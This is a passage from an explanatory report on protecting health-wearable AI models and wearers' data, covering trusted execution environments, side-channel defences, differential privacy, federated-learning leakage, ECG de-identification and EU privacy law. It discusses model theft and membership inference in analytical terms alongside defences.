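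The headline speed-up, 25.35 times at most and 5.85 times on average, is relative to GroupCover, which protects all layers but disguises many of them instead of running them in the TEE. The gain over Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the TEE, is smaller:

| Compared with | Phone-class board, average (maximum) | Raspberry Pi 3B+, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| GroupCover | 5.85× (25.35×) | 1.74× (2.53×) |
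| Occlumency | 4.32× (16.89×) | 2.11× (5.74×) |

A wearable would probably gain less from TensorShield. With the largest images, TensorShield ran the most complex network 16.89 times as fast as Occlumency did, but the simplest network only 1.66 times as fast, and heartbeat classifiers are much simpler still. On the Raspberry Pi, which had no usable graphics acceleration, TensorShield also used 61% more energy than an unprotected model. If a manufacturer trained a small network from scratch, there would be no public model to compare it with.

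The security result also depends on what Sun and colleagues exclude. Like Zhang and colleagues, they allow the attacker only a few queries, at most 1% of the number of training examples, and they do not try to stop labels from leaking information. They also exclude side channels. They consider protecting users' inputs "unnecessary" because the model runs on the user's own device, but this ignores thieves, other apps and anyone else who gains access to the device.

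### A TEE on a microcontroller

Huckelberry and colleagues conclude in their survey that several strong defences, including TEEs and memory encryption, are probably too demanding for TinyML devices. They note that two of Arm's simplest processor designs, the Cortex-M0 and M0+, lack TrustZone. But some microcontrollers have a version called TrustZone-M, and Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on one with a Cortex-M33 processor.

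Their board had 64 kilobytes of secure working memory, about a thousandth of what TensorShield had on the phone-class board. Their 76-kilobyte image classifier did not fit, and Nagarajan and Polachan's 173-kilobyte heartbeat network wouldn't either. The 42.3-kilobyte version of that network and the Arduino classifier could fit if enough memory remained for intermediate values. Memory is tight partly because the processor has to decrypt the weights into it. If read-out protection were reliable, the weights could stay in permanent storage.

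VECODI avoids the limit by temporarily locking part of the ordinary memory. The secure world checks the inference code, decrypts the hidden weights into the locked area and unlocks that area only while the model runs. It then wipes the temporary working data and locks the area again. This added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to an inference of about 1,161 milliseconds. Because the inference code stays outside the secure world, the trusted code there is 1,523 lines instead of 34,865, and a bug in the inference code should not expose the device's other secrets.

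In this test, VECODI hid only the last three layers, the kind of partial protection that worked poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. It can also hide a whole model if there is room. Another drawback is that while the model runs, the processor ignores interrupts, the signals that make it switch to another task. An ECG sensor taking 360 measurements a second would produce about 418 in that time, so a heart monitor might need separate circuitry to store them. With a network that takes 9 milliseconds, the sensor would produce only about three.

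VECODI also lets the manufacturer limit the number of inferences, to make surrogate attacks harder. A limit would give little protection to a monitor that classifies every heartbeat. At 70 beats a minute, normal use requires 100,800 inferences a day, about twice the 50,000 queries that Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues used to imitate an image classifier. A limit would be much more useful on a device that checks the heart once an hour, which would take almost six years to reach 50,000 inferences.

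The survey's conclusion about TEEs is right for the simplest chips but too broad for microcontrollers in general. According to the survey, TLS, the encryption used for secure web connections, is also unlikely to fit beside a model, since its code can take 45 to 300 kilobytes. But one of the survey's example boards has 2 megabytes of storage, and Nagarajan and Polachan's complete firmware fills only 744 kilobytes. That board would therefore have enough storage for TLS, though TLS might still use too much energy.

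### Hiding power use and radio emissions

TrustZone does not stop side-channel attacks. Kiri and colleagues leave these attacks out of scope, as does TensorShield, so a manufacturer worried about them would need additional defences.

Masking splits each secret number into random-looking parts. For example, a chip can combine the weight 0110 with a random number, 1011, by flipping each bit of the weight where the random number has a 1, which gives 1101. Neither 1011 nor 1101 reveals the weight by itself, and the chip picks a new random number each time. It is difficult to do arithmetic without ever putting the parts back together.

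*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) describes a masked neural network built on a reprogrammable chip. The network resisted basic power analysis over millions of traces, but an attacker might still combine measurements of several parts. The team therefore also shuffled the order in which the chip computes a layer's neurons. In theory, this multiplies the number of measurements an attacker needs by *N*², where *N* is the number of neurons in the layer. That factor is about a million for their layers of 1,010 neurons, but it would be only 1,024 for a 32-neuron layer in a heartbeat network.

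Side-channel defences are expensive:

| Defence | Cost | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Masking in custom hardware | 4.7 to 5.4 times the chip area multiplied by running time | Dubey and colleagues, image classifier |
| Masking in general | In the worst case, over 7 times the computing time and 11 times the working memory | Earlier research cited by Huckelberry and colleagues |
| Swapping between versions of the weights | 2.6 to 5.6 times the running time and up to 4.3 times the model size | *No TPU Left Behind*, image classifiers on a Google Edge TPU |

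The survey's pessimism is easier to defend here. If masking increased computation sevenfold, Akbari and colleagues' atrial fibrillation detector would take a second per result, which is longer than the interval between beats at 70 beats a minute. Running it after every beat would use about 0.7 watt-hours a day instead of 0.1. But a network that normally takes 9 milliseconds would take only 63. Masking may therefore be practical on a faster microcontroller with spare memory, though nobody appears to have measured it on a heartbeat classifier.

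*No TPU Left Behind* describes a defence for chips whose hardware the developer cannot change. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and the device picks among them at random for each inference, so the same weights do not keep producing the same emissions. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The researchers measured leakage with a *t*-score, which compares emissions for one repeated input with those for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage.

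With two versions of a small network's layers, the peak score for the second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only fell from 155 to 152. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5. But that test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and scores tend to grow with the square root of the number of traces. A score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000 traces, so an attacker who collected that many might still find a usable signal.

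The first layer matters most to wearers because it processes their signal directly. Its peak score was still 42 in the stronger test, and the researchers acknowledge that their defence protects weights but not inputs. Desai and colleagues hid heart rate by randomly varying the supply voltage, which could protect both weights and inputs, but Huckelberry and colleagues say many such techniques are not yet available in ordinary microcontrollers.

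### Whose secrets do these defences protect?

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, all published between 2019 and 2025. It sorted them by the main threat they addressed:

| Threat | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property, mainly model theft | 4 | 27 |
| Data privacy, including membership inference | 2 | 10 |
| Inputs altered to mislead a model | 6 | 0 |
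| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model or its results | 2 | 3 |
| Draining or overloading the device | 1 | 0 |

Intellectual property accounts for about a quarter of the attack papers. According to the review's abstract, half of the defences address it, but according to its conclusion, around two thirds do. The actual count is 27 of 44, or 61%, although the defence categories add up to only 43. Just two defence papers focused on TinyML, and both dealt with tampering.

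These numbers are a rough guide to researchers' priorities. There are only 17 attack papers, so a few more could change the shares considerably. The search for defences included the phrase "model protection", which favours work on theft. Some papers also address several threats, such as TensorShield, which is meant to prevent both theft and membership inference.

Still, the imbalance matches what the individual defences leave out. Dubey and colleagues, TensorShield and *Amulet* all exclude the privacy of inputs, so any of these defences could leave the wearer's heart signals readable.

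Locking the model does help some people besides the manufacturer. It makes membership inference harder, which benefits the people whose recordings trained the model, and it protects a wearer whose device has learned from their own heartbeats. Other defences against theft don't always have these benefits. For example, Huang and colleagues include watermarking, which hides a mark in a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy, but by then the thief already has whatever the model contains about its training data.

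If researchers cannot read a locked device's firmware, they may also struggle to check the company's claim that the device processes all data locally. Wearers might reasonably prefer a device whose behaviour is easier to verify, even if its model is also easier to copy.

Manufacturers could use the same hardware to protect wearers better. TrustZone-M can restrict access to sensors as well as memory, so a manufacturer could stop ordinary software from reading the heart sensor directly. Read-out protection can cover stored recordings and alerts too. In the lost ECG patch example, the finder, the colleague and the hospital employee all needed to read the patch's memory, so this inexpensive setting could stop all three.

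VECODI can also produce a signed proof, in about 230 milliseconds, that a particular device ran a particular model correctly. A doctor could use this proof to check that a rhythm result was genuine without receiving the ECG. The proof also creates a privacy risk. Each device signs with its own key, so anyone who collected several signed results could tell that they came from the same device.

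## Can the model and its outputs be made to hold less personal information?

Access controls on a model no longer protect anyone once a thief gets past them, and they don't stop people from reading an alert on the screen. A manufacturer can limit the damage in advance by training the model to retain little about any one training participant and by making the device release less about its wearer, though a product may do only one of these well.

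### Training with noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one entry. For every set *O* of models that training could produce,

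Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ

Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely one entry can make any outcome. At ε = 0.1, an entry can make an outcome about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, about 2.7 times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit, and it should be well below 1 divided by the number of entries. With 1,000 people and a δ of 1/1,000, a procedure that published each person's record with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would stay within these limits and still expose one person on average.

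Most developers use a method called DP-SGD, which changes ordinary training in two places:

1. The program picks a small random batch of examples and calculates the gradient of the model's error on each one.
2. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C*. If *C* is 1, it multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 0.2 and leaves one of length 0.5 alone.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the number of examples.
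4. It adjusts the parameters, adds this step's privacy cost to a running total, and starts again.

Clipping limits how far an unusual heartbeat can pull the model, and the noise hides what pull remains.

The guarantee also holds if the model is stolen. As *DataGuard* (2026) explains, any later analysis of a differentially private result keeps the same ε and δ, provided it doesn't use the private data again. A thief can therefore copy the model, read its parameters or train a surrogate on its outputs without weakening the guarantee. Further training on the same participants' data does weaken it, because the privacy budgets add up. Ten model updates at ε = 1 each could bring the total ε to 10.

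### What epsilon means for membership inference

Suppose *D* includes a certain person's data and *D*′ is the same dataset without it. Let *O* be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". Then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] is the attack's true-positive rate and Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] is its false-positive rate, so the definition becomes

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the same definition to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

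true-positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false-positive rate − δ) ÷ e^ε

The table uses whichever limit is lower, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ. The last column shows how confident an employer who started at 50% could become after a positive result.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Employer's estimate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% |
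| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99% |

At ε = 8, the first formula gives 2,981%, which rules out nothing, and the second rules out almost nothing. If a manufacturer advertises differential privacy without giving ε, customers therefore learn very little about how much privacy it provides.

Real attacks may be much less successful than these limits allow, because the guarantee has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends also testing models with realistic attacks. A model trained at ε = 8 might do well in such a test, but the evidence for its privacy would then come from the test rather than the guarantee.

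### One heartbeat or one person?

"One entry" can mean one heartbeat, one recording or everything a person contributed. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) distinguishes record-level from user-level privacy and connects them with a rule that the guarantee weakens from ε to λε when two datasets differ by λ records. In an example from *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a system protects each account at ε = 1, so a person with two accounts has a guarantee of only ε = 2.

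Wearables make this much worse because they collect so much data from each person. The Pulse-PPG model learned from about 6,900 segments per participant, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per segment would become about ε = 6,900 per participant, which gives no meaningful protection. A guarantee that covers one day also weakens when it is extended to a longer period. *DPolicy* (2025) notes that covering a month means treating 31 days as a group, so a daily ε of 0.1 becomes 3.1. The most successful membership attacks on EEG and ECG models combined all of a person's windows, and a guarantee for one window does not cover such attacks.

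According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), developers typically solve this by keeping only one randomly chosen record per person. That would leave Pulse-PPG with 120 of its 822,247 segments. The paper also shows how to keep several records per person and calculate each person's privacy guarantee more exactly than by simple multiplication. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026) instead reduces each patient's brain recording to a set of features and adds noise to the features once.

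A developer can also combine all of a person's gradients and clip the total, but this needs many participants. Take the Arduino heartbeat classifier, with its 18,500 parameters, and add noise to each parameter's total with a standard deviation equal to *C*. Across all the parameters, the noise has a length of about √18,500 ≈ 136 times *C* before the program divides by the batch size:

- with 512 heartbeats in a batch, 136 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.27 times the clipping limit
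- with 47 people in a batch, 136 ÷ 47 ≈ 2.9 times the limit
- with 5,000 people in a batch, 136 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 0.03 times the limit

The average gradient cannot be longer than the limit, so with 47 people each step would contain far more noise than information. Some of the noise cancels out over many steps, but each step also uses up some of the privacy budget. A study the size of Apple's probably has enough participants to protect all of each person's data, but a clinic with 200 heart patients probably does not, even though being in its data reveals much more about a person.

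### The cost on heart, brain and movement signals

Santos, Brito and Machado, in *Differentially Private ECG Heartbeat Classification*, trained a network with DP-SGD to distinguish normal heartbeats from those of people who had had a heart attack. It was 90% accurate at ε = 5. On a second collection of 5,000 heartbeats, with three classes, it handled normal beats well from ε = 0.5 upwards but missed many beats of the rarest class at every value of ε tested.

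That guarantee covers only a single heartbeat, and the protection is weak even there, since ε = 5 allows a true-positive rate of up to 99.3% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper also lists only one noise setting for all its privacy budgets, so it is unclear how the researchers reached each one.

Clipping and noise suppress patterns that appear in only a few training examples, so the model has trouble learning rare arrhythmias. Santos and colleagues tried to compensate by giving badly classified beats more weight in training. Mohammadi and colleagues found that privacy protections often reduce accuracy more for some groups of patients than for others, and that most studies do not check for this.

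Their review includes these results for body and sensor signals:

| Data | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| EEG and other sensors | 99.3% accuracy | 98.7% at ε = 1 |
| Medical time series | 88.5% accuracy | 75.3% at ε = 2, 78.2% at ε = 10 |
| Sensor data | 30% accuracy | 27% at ε = 10 |
| Sensor data, another study | AUC 0.59 | AUC 0.56 at ε = 1 |

The small accuracy losses in the last two rows are not reassuring, because those models had low accuracy to begin with. The EEG result is also hard to generalise. According to *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the trade-off between noise and accuracy is likely to be worse for brain signals than for most data, because studies are small, the signals are weak and people's brains differ.

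Developers can lose less accuracy to private training by starting from a model already trained on public data. Mohammadi and colleagues describe chest X-ray models that learned nothing useful when trained privately from scratch but stayed accurate when private training started from a pretrained version. A smartwatch maker could try the same with a pulse model trained on public data.

### Federated learning and what its updates reveal

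In federated learning, devices train a shared model without uploading their recordings. A server sends the current model to many watches, each watch trains it on its own data, and the server averages the models they send back, giving more weight to watches with more data. If one watch has 300 examples and sets a parameter to 0.8, and another has 100 and sets it to 0.4, the new value is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 400 = 0.7.

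Federated learning avoids a central store of heartbeats, but the server may see each watch's version of the model before averaging. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by a server that follows the rules but tries to learn private information. The server holds some movement recordings it knows came from one participant and some from other people. It runs both sets through the model that participant uploaded and trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart.

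The researchers tested this on five public collections of movement data from phones and body-worn sensors. After several rounds of training, the attack was 66 to 92% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The 92% result came from a test with two common safeguards against memorisation switched on, and these safeguards made little difference overall.

Chen and colleagues call this membership inference, but the recordings they tested did not have to be in the training data. The attack identified which of two or three people a recording came from. It succeeded even though the shared models were about as accurate on new data as on training data, because a model trained on one person's walk works best on that person's walk. Picking one wearer out of thousands would be harder, and the attacker must already have labelled recordings of the target.

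Bock, Hopp and colleagues, in *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, needed no recordings of the target. They used gradient inversion, which works backwards from an update to the data behind it, and recovered activity labels but not the raw signals. The method relies on the last layer of the network, which has one bias for each activity. For a batch of data, the gradient of that bias is

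average probability the model gave the activity − the activity's actual share of the batch

Suppose 60 of 100 windows show running and the model gives running an average probability of 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If no windows showed running, the gradient would equal the average probability, which cannot be negative, so a negative gradient proves that the wearer ran. The attacks then estimate how many windows belong to each activity.

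Bock and colleagues tested this on 18 people doing outdoor sports and 22 doing laboratory work, using models small enough for wearables. Each batch held 100 overlapping one-second windows, covering about 50 seconds of movement. The table shows the average accuracy of the three attacks that use biases against already trained models, with each activity weighted equally.

| Order of the windows | Sports | Laboratory work |
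|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 71% | 47% |
| In the order recorded | 81% | 71% |

Windows in their original order leak more because 50 seconds of movement often contain only one activity. Clipping the gradients did little by itself. Clipping and noise together made the attacks' estimates of the labels much less exact, but the attacks could still tell whether an activity was present more than half the time, and up to 80% of the time in one case. The researchers did not calculate an ε for this noise, so the result does not show that a proper privacy budget would fail. They recommend that devices collect data from a mix of activities and shuffle it before sending an update.

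For a heart monitor, the label might be "atrial fibrillation" instead of "running", and most wearers would produce batches containing only normal beats. An update from a wearer with an arrhythmia could then stand out, though none of these studies tested this.

One remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals to the server only the sum of many updates. Another is for each device to add differential privacy noise before sending anything. Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, tested added noise on ECGs divided among ten simulated hospitals. Without noise, their best federated model had an AUROC of 0.782. They recommend ε = 4 for clinical use and report that noise overwhelms learning when the AUROC falls to about 0.61. Storing the model in eight bits barely reduced performance further.

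Their guarantee covers one ten-second recording. In their data that is almost the same as covering one person, since 18,885 patients supplied 21,799 recordings, but a watch could produce thousands of such recordings a day. Even when each person supplies only one recording, ε = 4 allows an attacker to identify up to 55% of the recordings used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Earlier work suggests that stricter privacy budgets substantially reduce performance. Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had 1.56 million hospital ECG recordings, according to Akyol and colleagues, but still needed an ε of at least 1,000 to match an ordinary model, according to Santos and colleagues.

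Movement data may tolerate more noise. In *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), a federated model for recognising exercises failed at ε = 0.1, mixed up similar exercises at ε = 0.5, and made only a few mistakes at ε = 1, mostly between similar movements.

### Coarser and rarer results

The methods described so far protect people whose data trains a model. Protecting a wearer who only uses the finished product requires the device to reveal less. The simplest way is to send fewer and less detailed results, such as one yes-or-no answer a day instead of one an hour.

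Reporting only whether an irregular rhythm occurred each day can discard a lot of clinically useful information. Suppose a patient has an irregular rhythm in 30% of hours, and treatment cuts this to 10%. If hours were independent, the watch would report "yes" on 99.98% of days before treatment and 92% afterwards, so a doctor could hardly see that the treatment was working. A daily count of affected hours would show the improvement without revealing which hours were affected.

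A device can also randomise its yes-or-no answers. If it reports the true answer with probability e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise, each answer has a differential privacy guarantee of ε. At ε = 1, it reports the true answer 73% of the time. Researchers counting arrhythmias across a million wearers can correct for the known error rate, but a healthy wearer would get a false alarm on more than a quarter of days. The ε values also add up, so 30 daily answers at ε = 1 have a total ε of 30, and someone who saw them all could guess a lasting condition from the majority.

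Some researchers add the noise in the sensor itself. *E-MagDiP* (2026) proposes this for EEG headsets whose wearers do not trust the server. It also describes earlier work that made motion and temperature readings noisier by changing the sensors' sampling rate, filters and range. One headset required 34 microvolts of noise. Brain signals at the scalp often measure only tens of microvolts, so this method may work better for averaging over many people than for diagnosing one person.

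None of these measures stops a thief who can read detailed records left in the device's memory. They also do not remove anything from the model, so label-only membership attacks remain possible.

### Hiding age and sex in an ECG

A device or hospital that has to share more than a label could remove the traits the recipient doesn't need. Otherwise those traits tend to persist, like the age information Brag found in pulse embeddings. In *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2024) predicted sex, age group and self-reported race from hospital records with AUROCs of up to 0.851, 0.869 and 0.810. They could also predict these traits from the internal representations of models trained for other tasks.

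PP-VAE, a model from the University of Kansas, is designed to remove patients' demographic traits from ECGs. According to HospiMedica International's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* (2026), it combines a variational autoencoder with adversarial training. The autoencoder compresses a signal into an embedding from which it can reconstruct the signal. In adversarial training, another network is typically trained to predict the patient's demographic traits from the embedding, while the autoencoder is trained to make those predictions fail.

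The embeddings could still be used to predict how well the heart pumps, whether its wall has thickened, and whether the patient would die within five years. In the university's announcement, *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms*, Lynch (2026) calls the model's performance competitive with other methods but gives no figures for how much clinical performance was lost or how well an attacker could still guess age or sex.

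Some information about age has to remain, because age is among the strongest predictors of death within five years. An embedding that ranks patients well by that risk will usually rank them partly by age. In the University of Kansas' *Protecting patient privacy using AI*, Sumaiya Shomaji speaks of concealing everything related to a person's identity. The study's lead, Fairuz Shadmani Shishir, told Lynch that the goal was to reduce exposure, a description that fits the method better.

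Adversarial training shows only that the adversary used in training failed. An attacker could train a stronger one, especially since PP-VAE's developers plan to publish the model. PP-VAE also deliberately leaves heart disease visible, and it offers no privacy guarantee to the patients whose ECGs trained it. Its developers built it for sharing data between institutions, and a watch would need a smaller version.

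### HealthGuard: noise before upload

*HealthGuard* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for wearables that upload measurements. The device keeps only the points where a signal changes noticeably, adds random noise to each and sends them. The server fills the gaps with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings.

The reported results look excellent. The data kept 94.2% of its usefulness, the average relative error was 6.5%, and membership attacks succeeded only 8.7% of the time. Sending fewer points seems to help, since without that step attacks succeeded 15.8 percentage points more often and usefulness fell by 16.9%.

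The 8.7% figure cannot be ordinary accuracy. If an attacker were right only 8.7% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members, they could reverse every answer and be right 91.3% of the time. The paper does not define the rate precisely enough to compare it with other attacks.

The error figure compares averages across all the devices, so it is a poor guide to the error for any one patient. The system's basic formula sets the average size of the noise to the signal's range divided by ε. For heart rates between 40 and 180 beats a minute and ε = 1, readings would be off by an average of 140 beats a minute before filtering. Filtering and averaging over many people remove much of this error, but they could also remove the signs of a brief arrhythmia.

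The privacy guarantee also has gaps. It protects a single measurement, not all of a person's data or a day's worth of it. The device adds noise to the values it sends but not to the times it sends them, and those times reveal when the wearer's body changed. The proof also requires a scaling factor between 0 and ½, but the printed formula, 2e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), gives values from 1 to 2. The formula may be a misprint, but a device that used it as printed could add less noise than the guarantee needs.

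Wang, Kim and colleagues simulated the wearable on a desktop computer, using two datasets, of 9 and 15 people. They report that processing takes 2 milliseconds per sample and uses 38 millijoules per 1,000 samples. At one heart-rate reading a second, that is about 3.3 joules a day, which is trivial. A 360-hertz ECG would use about 1,180 joules a day, over three times what Akbari and colleagues' atrial fibrillation detector would use if it ran on every beat. HealthGuard also handles only recordings of limited length, whereas a watch may run for years.

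### Splitting a seizure detector

A headset can run the first layers of a neural network and send their output to a server, which runs the rest. *Hardware-Assisted Privacy-Preserving Multi-Channel EEG Computational Headwear* (Aziz, Chhaglani and colleagues) tested this design on EEG from 33 epilepsy patients in hospital. The complete network was 96.25% accurate and detected 88.75% of the ten-second stretches that contained a seizure.

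To choose where to split the model, they compared the raw signal with each layer's output using six measures, including correlation and reconstruction error, and averaged the results into a score that is higher when the two are less alike.

| Last layer on the headset | Size on the headset | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 3.88 kB | 0.66 |
| Second convolutional layer | 28.12 kB | 0.70 |
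| Fourth convolutional layer | 509.62 kB | 0.82 |
| First fully connected layer | 20,990 kB | 0.36 |

The paper's abstract gives the fourth layer's score and size as the second layer's. The difference matters for small hardware because many microcontrollers could hold 28 kilobytes but not 510.

Splitting a network does not change its calculations, so it does not reduce accuracy, but the detector stops working when the connection fails. The detector's accuracy is uncertain because the researchers cut 1,320 hours of recordings, with under 23 minutes of seizures, to 88 minutes with a more even balance of seizure and non-seizure data. A patient wearing the headset all day could get many more false alarms than the test suggests.

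The privacy score is weak evidence because Aziz and colleagues never tried to reconstruct anyone's EEG. A signal played backwards could look very different from the original by some of these measures, yet anyone could reverse it. Lee and colleagues rebuilt ECGs from embeddings by training a network on matching pairs of the two, and a server operator could collect such pairs for EEG by wearing the headset. The operator also runs the final layers, so it learns about every detected seizure without reconstructing anything.

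## What does the law require when health data stays on the device?

Locking a model, training it with noise and releasing fewer results all cost money or accuracy, and some manufacturers will do these things only if the law makes them. Legislators wrote most health-privacy laws for organisations that receive people's data, so a watch that keeps everything to itself fits them badly. Whether a law applies depends on what triggers it:

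| Trigger | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processing personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | Washington's My Health My Data Act, on a broad reading |
| Collecting, receiving or accessing data | ePrivacy Directive; research access under the European Health Data Space | HIPAA; California's privacy law |
| Offering or selling a product | Cyber Resilience Act; medical-device rules; AI Act | Health Breach Notification Rule; medical-device rules |

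A company that keeps health data on the device can avoid the legal duties that come with collecting it, but still has to meet those that apply to selling the device.

### Who is responsible for what happens on the wrist?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines processing as almost any operation on personal data, including recording, storing and using it. A watch that classifies its wearer's heartbeat therefore processes personal data even if it has no network connection. Most duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how the data is processed.

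The wearer has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts people who process data for purely personal or household reasons. Under recital 18, part of the law's explanatory introduction, this exemption does not extend to controllers or processors that provide the means for such processing. But recital 78 only encourages product makers to build in data protection, which controllers are required to do. This suggests that selling a product does not by itself make a company a controller.

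A company can be a controller without seeing any personal data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that the operator of a Facebook fan page shared responsibility for the processing of visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics. The operator had helped choose what Facebook measured. A watch manufacturer also chooses what its product measures, how long the product keeps the results and what triggers an alert.

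The law is probably best read as making a manufacturer's responsibility depend on its continuing control over the processing. A company that sells a finished watch and receives no data from it afterwards is in much the same position as a maker of bathroom scales. A company that receives crash reports containing heart readings, or uses wearers' results to improve its model, is a controller for that processing. Software updates are a borderline case because they let the manufacturer change what the watch detects without receiving any data. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question for wearables.

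The ePrivacy Directive applies more narrowly. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or gains access to information there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in 2024 guidelines that gaining access includes receiving results the device computes itself, once software sends them over a network. A heart-rhythm label computed on the watch therefore gets the same protection as the raw ECG. If neither leaves the watch, the manufacturer has not gained access to either.

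### Health data, including what a signal implies

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data and other "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. For a consumer watch, the most likely exception is explicit consent. Health data means personal data that reveal something about a person's health status, such as an atrial fibrillation alert.

Health data can also include less obvious measurements. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal sensitive information can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. An estimate of arterial age probably qualifies, but a log of unusable readings that shows when someone sleeps may not.

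In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court decided that if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set. This affects raw signals such as a pulse waveform, which contains both the heart rate and signs of stiff arteries. A company that uploads the waveform would struggle to argue that it wanted only the heart rate. It would be in a better position if it calculated the heart rate on the watch and deleted the waveform.

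The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. This rule covers a watch that unlocks when it recognises its wearer's pulse, but not one that only counts the pulse, even though both could use the same waveform.

### When is a trained model anonymous?

A manufacturer is usually the controller for the data it used in training. Ireland's privacy regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether the finished model still contains personal data, and the Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It found that a model consisting only of parameters is not necessarily anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters even if the model's designers never meant it to reproduce that data.

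According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

A regulator has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. What they are likely to use depends on cost, time, available technology and the other information an attacker could obtain.

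This makes model theft and membership inference legally relevant. The assessment has to cover direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, so a company cannot rely on hiding the parameters if buyers can read them from the chip. The Board distinguishes a model that only employees can use from one that is available to an unknown number of people, and a model inside every watch on sale is much closer to the latter. Hiding confidence scores would help with the second condition but not with the first.

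The Board names membership inference among the attacks that companies could test for, and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. It also requires the risk to be insignificant for every participant, so an attack that barely beats guessing on average could still defeat a claim of anonymity if it reliably exposed a few people with unusual heartbeats.

"Insignificant" has no numerical definition. The Board considers effective privacy techniques, such as differential privacy, crucial but does not say which ε would be enough. At ε = 1 for each person, someone who was 50% sure that a participant's data was included could become at most 73% sure. A regulator might find 73% too high for a study of heart-failure patients, or might accept it because real attacks were much less successful.

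The Board suggests that companies document, among other things, the ratio of training data to model parameters. This ratio is easy to misread for wearables. The Arduino heartbeat classifier has 18,500 parameters, and its training database contains roughly 110,000 heartbeats from 47 people. About six heartbeats per parameter sounds reassuring, but the model also has about 390 parameters per person. Since membership attacks can combine all of a person's heartbeats, a regulator should ask how many people are in the training data.

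Personalised models are harder to treat as anonymous. The Board's example of a model that cannot be anonymous is one adjusted to imitate a particular person's voice. A rhythm classifier adjusted to one wearer is not an exact match, because it does not imitate anyone. But its parameters still relate to an identifiable individual if the adjustments describe the wearer's normal heartbeat and the device belongs to a known person.

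The classification has large consequences:

- If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it. Even unlawful training should not make its later operation unlawful, although the company would remain liable for the training, and the GDPR would still apply to any wearers' data it collected.
- If the model contains personal data, storing it and distributing it are also processing. A wearable maker that buys a pulse model from another company would have to make an appropriate check that the developer had not trained it unlawfully.
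- If the company cannot show that its measures were effective, a regulator can find that it failed to meet its duty of accountability, even if nobody has carried out an attack.

The Opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts. It also does not analyze Article 9, which is a serious gap for health models. The Board discusses at length when a company can train a model based on its "legitimate interest", but a company using health data also needs an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent or scientific research.

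### The proposal to narrow "personal data"

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* explains that the Commission linked this change to a September 2025 judgment on pseudonymised data, which carry code numbers instead of names.

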